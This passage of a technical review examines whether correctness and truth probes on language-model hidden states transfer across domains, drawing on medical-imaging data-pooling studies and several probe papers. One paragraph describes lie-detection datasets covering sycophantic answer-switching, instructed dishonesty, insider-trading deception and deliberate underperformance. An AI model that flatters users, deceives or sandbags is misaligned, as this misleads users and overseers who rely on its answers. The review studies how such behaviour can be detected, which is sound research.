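The same question arises in image recognition. CLIP, which learns by matching images with their captions, loses unusually little accuracy when the style or source of the images changes. This could be due to any of several differences from earlier image models, including its training objective, its use of language, and the size and content of its training set. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested these explanations one at a time and ruled out the objective, the language and the size, but found that changing which collection of images the model trained on substantially changed its robustness.

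This result supports the view that data can matter more than method, but none of the objectives the study compared was a domain-generalization method. The result also shows the effect of choosing one collection over another, not of combining them. A developer relying on it might look for one good source rather than many.

### How an added source can hurt

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (*When More is Less*, 2023) trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays from four collections, which they treat as four hospitals. For each pair of hospitals and each of nine labels, they compared training on the first hospital with training on both. They tested on both hospitals and recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

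Adding X-rays from a second hospital to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though half the test data came from that hospital. When the total number of X-rays was held fixed, so that the training data became more varied but not larger, accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

The harm came from differences in how common each disease was. In one collection 26% of X-rays showed edema (fluid in the lungs), and in another only 1.2% did. When a network trains on both, recognizing the hospital helps it predict the label. Recognizing the hospital is also easy. For two pairs of hospitals, a network could tell which hospital in the pair an X-ray came from with 99.6% accuracy, using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the image.

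A network that uses this shortcut should improve on diseased patients at the high-prevalence hospital and on healthy patients at the other, and get worse on everyone else. Compton and colleagues found that pattern in 37 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data did harm.

The same can happen with question datasets. Suppose a language model answers 90% of trivia questions and 30% of mathematics problems correctly, and a probe learns both rates. The probe is then applied to a new dataset where 60% of answers are correct but the hidden states look like those for mathematics. For one answer, the rest of the evidence favours "correct" by two to one. With the new dataset's base rate, the odds are 1.5 × 2, or 3 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.75. The probe uses the mathematics rate instead, so its odds are 3/7 × 2 and it outputs 0.46. A developer who withholds every answer scored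 below 0.5 would withhold this one, even though it is probably right. A probe trained only on trivia would not have learned the mathematics rate, so it could not have applied it here.

This kind of error mainly affects thresholds and calibration. AUROC can miss it, which is partly why Compton and colleagues chose worst-group accuracy. The error can also affect ranking. In Tsue and colleagues' study of breast scans, balancing the data from the two countries raised AUROC within each country.

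Compton and colleagues also tried balancing the data by dropping X-rays from one hospital until the disease was equally common in both. This beat unbalanced pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt, but it also beat training on one hospital in only 33 of them. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had already helped, probably because it discards data. With dataset size held fixed, balanced pooling still did worse than training on a single hospital in 16% of comparisons.

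Pooling may have worked so well for Liu and colleagues partly because their datasets were balanced. They built wrong examples to go with the right ones in every dataset, so an example's dataset was probably little help in predicting its label. A developer who grades a model's real answers doesn't control how many are right, and may need to sample equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each dataset to get the same benefit.

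### Sources that are too different

An added source can also do harm without creating a shortcut, by pulling the predictor toward patients or questions unlike those it will be used on. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this by predicting which intensive care patients would die, using records from 12 American hospitals. Adding one hospital's records raised logistic regression's AUROC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

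They looked for a way to predict which added data would help. Differences in patients' age, sex, race and mortality did not significantly correlate with how badly a predictor transferred between two hospitals. A better guide was the confidence of a classifier trained to tell the two hospitals' records apart. Transfer was worse when the classifier was more confident, although the correlation was only −0.30.

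They then used this score to choose three hospitals to add to the training data. For one target hospital, training on its own data gave an AUROC of 0.842. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. A mixture drawn from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. These differences are small, and each test set had only 400 patients, most of whom survived. The result also depended on the model. For another hospital, adding even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved a neural network.

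According to Shen and colleagues, the related paper *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) found that the performance of image models depends heavily on the source of their pretraining data.

These findings suggest adding similar data, whereas Liu and colleagues' suggest adding varied data. Part of the reason is that Shen and colleagues knew which hospital they wanted to serve and had records from it. A developer who knows the target domain and has ungraded hidden states from it can also select similar data, because the similarity score worked about equally well without the outcomes, though this would be adaptation rather than domain generalization. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask can't measure similarity to their questions, but a varied pool raises the chance that some source resembles them, as arithmetic may have done for GSM8K.

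### Variety against a better method

Liu and colleagues come closest to directly comparing the effects of data and method, because they trained both a logistic-regression probe and a fully fine-tuned model on small and varied data. With TruthfulQA alone, the probe scored 54.4% on the test datasets and fine-tuning scored 56.5%. With 41 datasets, the scores were 69.2% and 77.7%. Changing the data added 14.8 to 21.2 points, and changing the method added 2.1 to 8.5. Variety mattered more in this comparison, but it also increased the advantage of fine-tuning, so the two effects can't simply be ranked.

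Neither of these methods uses domain labels. Testing the stronger claim would require comparing pooled training on many datasets with a method such as GroupDRO or Feature-Critic on fewer datasets, using the same total resources. None of the studies in this section makes that comparison. CHORD's gain from meta-learning was measured with a fixed set of source models, so it doesn't show whether adding more source models to the pooled version would have produced as large a gain.

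The effort each approach takes is hard to compare. If ten graded answers per dataset are enough, grading takes little work, and most of the effort of adding variety goes into finding datasets with reliable reference answers and writing prompts for them. Methods that use domain labels need no new data, but they take more tuning. They may also need variety. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem implies that IRM can handle more kinds of unreliable feature as the number of source domains grows, so assembling 41 datasets for pooling also creates better conditions for IRM.

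## Whether domains share a correctness signal

Pooled training and methods that use domain labels both need some feature of the hidden states that indicates correctness in the source datasets and in the new one. Two studies have looked for such a feature in detail and seem to disagree. Azizian and colleagues conclude that language models have several "geometries of truth", each specific to a task. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports directions that separate truth from falsehood across many domains. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies differ in whether the training data included the test domain and in what the probes had to judge.

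### Separate probes for seven tasks

Azizian and colleagues trained a separate logistic-regression probe on each of their seven datasets: BioASQ, SVAMP, GSM8K and four sets of mostly general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA and SQuAD). They got similar results across Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and across the two layers and two token positions they used in each model.

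To find out why most of the probes failed to transfer, they compared the probes' weight vectors using cosine similarity, which is 0 when two vectors are perpendicular. In the main experiment, on Qwen, most pairs of probes had a similarity below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had a similarity above 0.7. Across the 42 pairings of a training dataset with a different test dataset, more similar probes transferred better, but the correlation was only 0.59, so similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

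Sparse probes predicted correctness about as well as the ordinary ones. They were trained with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The sparse probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions overlapped by more than 30% in the dimensions they used, but most pairs overlapped by less than 15%.

Low overlap between tasks may not mean that they rely on different information, because when several dimensions carry the same information, this penalty keeps one of them almost arbitrarily. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, retrained sparse classifiers on the same domain with five random seeds and found that the selected sets of neurons overlapped by only 47% on average. Their classifiers chose from hundreds of thousands of neurons, compared with 3,584 dimensions in the seven-task study, so their selection was probably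 less stable. Still, a 15% overlap between two tasks is hard to interpret unless we also know the overlap between two probes for the same task.

### Pooling six tasks and testing on the seventh

The stronger evidence comes from Azizian and colleagues, who trained a probe on six tasks pooled together and tested it on a seventh, holding out each task in turn. On every held-out task, the probe did substantially worse than one trained on that task.

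They then tried to build a probe for the seventh task from a weighted combination of the other six probes, choosing the weights using graded answers from the seventh task. The combination still performed worse than the task's own probe, so the six probes lacked something the seventh task needed. A direction that works for all seven tasks could still exist, because it need not be a combination of the six.

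A probe trained on all seven tasks together, however, did nearly as well on each task as that task's own probe, and so did a probe made by adding up the seven tasks' weight vectors. Azizian and colleagues take the success of addition as a sign that the directions are nearly perpendicular, arguing that overlapping ones would have interfered. But adding seven identical probes would rank answers exactly as one does, so the result rules out only strongly conflicting directions.

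The summed probe's result may even suggest that the domains share some signal. If the seven directions were unrelated and every probe's scores varied equally on every dataset, adding the other six would lower a probe's AUROC from 0.85 to about 0.65. The summed probe lost much less than that, so either the probes' scores vary little on one another's datasets or the probes have some signal in common.

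The researchers trained a more flexible classifier, a "mixture of probes" with 16 small neural networks and a gating layer that chose which networks to use for each hidden state. It only matched the pooled linear probe on the held-out task, even when they tuned its settings on that task. This makes it unlikely that the pooled probe failed because it was linear. The mixture used no domain labels, though, so it didn't test whether enforcing invariance across domains would help.

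### Setting a safer threshold

A developer who can't improve the ranking could still try to limit how many wrong answers are accepted. Azizian and colleagues aimed to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a held-out task. They used conformal prediction, which uses the scores of known wrong answers to set the threshold so that at most the chosen share exceed it. The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. A held-out task violates this condition, so they also tried a multi-task version that allows for variation between tasks.

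| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The multi-task version met the target comfortably, but it rejected about three-quarters of the right answers. The standard version met the target only on average. It still improved on the default threshold in both respects without changing the ranking, so a poor threshold was part of the problem.

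The standard version accepted 56% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, whereas a rule that accepted answers at random would accept both at the same rate. The pooled probes therefore kept some ability to rank answers on tasks they had never seen, though their signal was weaker on those tasks.

### Five kinds of truth and several kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses written statements instead of graded answers. Its main datasets contain true and false statements of five types: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Gemini-3-Pro wrote all but the ethical statements, and the researchers filtered its output by hand.

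Other datasets concern lying. In one, Llama-3.3-70B answers a science question, then answers it again after a user who claims expertise proposes a different answer. The study counts switching to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. In another, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements count as lies. Three more come from earlier work on deception and cover insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-playing.

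The main probes were logistic regressions on hidden states from layer 33, averaged over the response. Each had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five types of truth transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the inverted dataset.

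The probe trained on the inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, well below chance. The labels could explain this through posterior drift, since a probe that learned to classify true statements as lies will rank ordinary statements backwards.

Chat training also affected how much signal the domains shared. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat-trained versions. Two datasets that share a signal in one language model therefore may not share it in another.

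One probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. The researchers conclude that general truth directions exist even where transfer between two domains fails. But every test domain was also in the training data, as in the seven-task pool above.

Even a linear probe can work in all its training domains without any shared signal. One dimension of the hidden state might indicate correctness in trivia and stay constant in mathematics, while another does the reverse. A probe that weights both equally would work in those two domains but not necessarily in a third. The study suggests that its general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones. Transfer among the five types of truth is better evidence of a shared signal, because those probes had no training data from the test domain.

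### Why plain cosine similarity misleads

The probes for definitional and empirical statements transferred almost perfectly, yet the cosine similarity between their weight vectors was near zero. Low cosine similarity is therefore poor evidence that two domains share no signal.

Cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, including those in which the hidden states hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* instead uses Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probes with weights $a$ and $b$, it is

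$$\frac{a\cdot\Sigma b}{\sqrt{(a\cdot\Sigma a)(b\cdot\Sigma b)}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test domain. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on that domain.

For example, suppose the hidden states have two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 1 and 0.01, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The weights look nearly opposite, with a plain cosine similarity of −0.8, but the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.83 because the dimension on which they disagree barely varies across examples.

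Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis measure predicted transfer AUROC with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for plain cosine similarity. Three of the same researchers tested the measure further in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), using three language models, several layers and 24 datasets. Its $R^2$ was above 0.93 in every further condition, while the $R^2$ for plain cosine similarity fell as low as 0.06.

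They also explain why the relationship is close to a straight line. Let $s$ be the gap between the average scores of the two classes in the test domain, divided by the spread of scores within each class. If the classes are equally common and their scores follow normal distributions, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{similarity}\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the similarity is with the test domain's own best probe. With $s=1$ the two values are 0.76 and 0.45, and with $s=2$ they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten at similar rates, so AUROC is roughly 0.5 plus 0.56 times the similarity.

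The approximation requires the test domain's own probe to separate the classes almost perfectly. In the datasets that Ying and colleagues used, the best value of $s$ was above 20. A correctness probe with an AUROC of 0.80 on its own dataset has an $s$ of only about 1.2. In simulations where the best $s$ was between 0.1 and 2, different tasks followed different lines and the overall $R^2$ fell to 0.67. Unequal base rates also change the slope. The measure may therefore predict transfer less well for graded answers. It also needs labelled data from the test domain, so developers can't use it to forecast performance on a dataset they haven't graded.

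In at least one study of answers, too, a correctness direction transferred between domains despite low cosine similarity. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) defined this direction as the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong multiple-choice options. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the directions for ARC-Challenge and MMLU biology had a cosine similarity below 0.16. But choosing options with the ARC direction raised accuracy on MMLU biology by 20 points over choosing the model's most probable option. The researchers computed each MMLU direction from only 10 to 30 examples, so noise could have lowered the similarity.

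Plain cosine similarity is symmetric, so it also can't explain transfer that works in only one direction. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe for a model's verification of its own answers had an AUROC of 0.934 when trained on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and tested on TriviaQA, but 0.587 when trained on TriviaQA and tested on MNLI.

These results weaken the argument from perpendicular weight vectors, but the probes Azizian and colleagues trained still ranked answers poorly on held-out mathematics and biology.

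### Separating general directions from specific ones

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also tries to isolate directions of each kind, with a procedure called Stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection). It has two stages:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together and scale its direction $v$ to length 1. Replace each hidden state $h$ with $h-(h\cdot v)\,v$, which removes that direction. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat.
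2. Once several general directions are gone, do the same for each domain separately.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After the researchers removed the general directions, they could still train accurate probes for individual domains, but these probes performed close to chance in other domains. Hidden states therefore held both signals shared across domains and signals specific to one domain.

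A second experiment found directions that are only partly general. The researchers used LEACE, which removes all the information a linear probe could use to predict the labels in a chosen domain. After they erased one type of truth, probes trained on another type remained perfect on their own domain but transferred to only some of the remaining domains, depending on which type was erased.

The first stage trains on merged data without domain labels or an invariance penalty, so the general directions it finds are products of pooled training. They are evidence of what pooling can find when it has data from every domain.

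### What happens on a dataset left out of the pool

Both main studies found that one linear probe can work on every domain in its training data, but they don't establish how often pooled training works on a new domain. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Confidence Manifold* with TruthfulQA, SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to fact-check). They trained one probe on TruthfulQA alone and others on three of the datasets, testing each of those on the fourth. The last two columns are average AUROCs over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER.

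| Language model | TruthfulQA probe on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA probe on the other datasets | Pooled probe on the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

For Qwen2-7B, probes trained on the test dataset itself averaged 0.93, and probes trained on three other datasets pooled together did nearly as well. This result is much more encouraging than the seven-task study's, and Liu and colleagues also found encouraging results with a larger pool. The average excludes HaluEval, on which the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47.

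The most likely reason for the difference is the source of the wrong answers. Cho and colleagues used answers supplied with the datasets, while Azizian and colleagues graded what each model wrote. Asking Qwen2-7B whether a supplied answer was correct gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, so the model could already distinguish most of the false answers from true ones. It will often fail to detect its own mistakes, since it gave those answers higher probability than the alternatives when it wrote them. A direction that tracks whether the model classifies an answer as false could therefore transfer well between sets of supplied answers and still be a poor predictor of the model's own errors.

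Armstrong and colleagues saw a similar result when they moved from multiple-choice to free-text answers. They had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the ARC direction to choose one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's single most likely answer and 46.7% for perfect selection among the five. They attribute the failure to the different answer format, which could also be part of the explanation.

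Results on transfer between arithmetic and factual knowledge also differ between studies. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on written equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52". At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, its average AUROC on statements about the locations of cities was 0.96. In the seven-task study, probes mostly failed to transfer between mathematics and factual questions, both in Llama-3.1-8B and in other models. The two studies' tasks differ in difficulty as well as in who wrote the answers, and transfer to the city statements was already weak from equations with two operations.

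Poulis and colleagues also show that apparent sharing depends on the layer. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on those statements from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to zero, meaning it nearly always ranked false ones above true ones. By the middle layers it handled both kinds. Even at layer 25, a probe trained to check counts over two cities scored only 0.57 on counts over five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Early layers can't explain the failures in the seven-task study, which used the last layer and one about three-quarters of the way through the model.

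### Other tests on the model's own answers

In most tests that use a model's own answers, the signal transfers poorly between domains. Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five language models, using six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code. Average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Transfer between law and science was a partial exception, with an AUROC of 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other.

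Some of their transfers were far below chance, such as 0.210 from code to moral judgement in one model. They suggest that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. Tasks with two possible answers allow a simpler explanation. If a model answers "yes" too often in one task and "no" too often in the other, a classifier that detects "yes" will predict errors in the first and correct answers in the second. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 examples.

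Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained a logistic regression probe on RAGTruth, which combines question answering, summarization and writing text from data tables. The probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth and 0.51 on SQuAD. Differences in error rates between tasks inflated the RAGTruth score. LLaMA-2-7B made errors in 86% of the data-table answers, so a rule that marked all of those answers as wrong and all others as right scored 0.71. Within each of the three tasks, the probe scored only 0.64 to 0.69, so the drop from 0.80 to 0.51 overstates how much signal it lost on SQuAD.

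Probes seem to transfer somewhat better between reasoning tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed chains of thought (written-out reasoning) on 25 tasks. In two language models, transfer was above chance for 587 of 600 pairs of tasks. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. Transfer between arithmetic and the other types was weaker, at 0.55 to 0.63. These results suggest that the tasks share a common but weak signal. QAOD's results on BioASQ also suggest that factual questions and biology share more than ordinary probes detect.

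### What a shared direction would mean for invariance methods

If a new domain shares a correctness signal with the sources, pooling may find it without an invariance penalty. Suppose each dataset's probe is the sum of a general vector of length 1 and a dataset-specific vector of length 3, and the specific vectors are perpendicular to the general one and to each other. A single dataset's probe has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the general vector. Averaging the probes shrinks the specific part, so the similarity rises to 0.63 with six datasets and 0.90 with 40. Pooled training doesn't exactly average the probes, but in the seven-task study it performed about as well as adding them.

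Invariance methods can help more when pooling doesn't cancel out the domain-specific directions. The LEACE experiment found directions that predict correctness in some domains but not in others. If all of a developer's source datasets share such a direction, pooling will keep it no matter how many such datasets she adds. An invariance penalty can reject it only if its relation to correctness differs among the sources.

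The penalty also might not select a shared direction. All the evidence above is about ranking within a domain, and strict IRM can rule out a direction that ranks answers well in every domain if the datasets' base rates differ.
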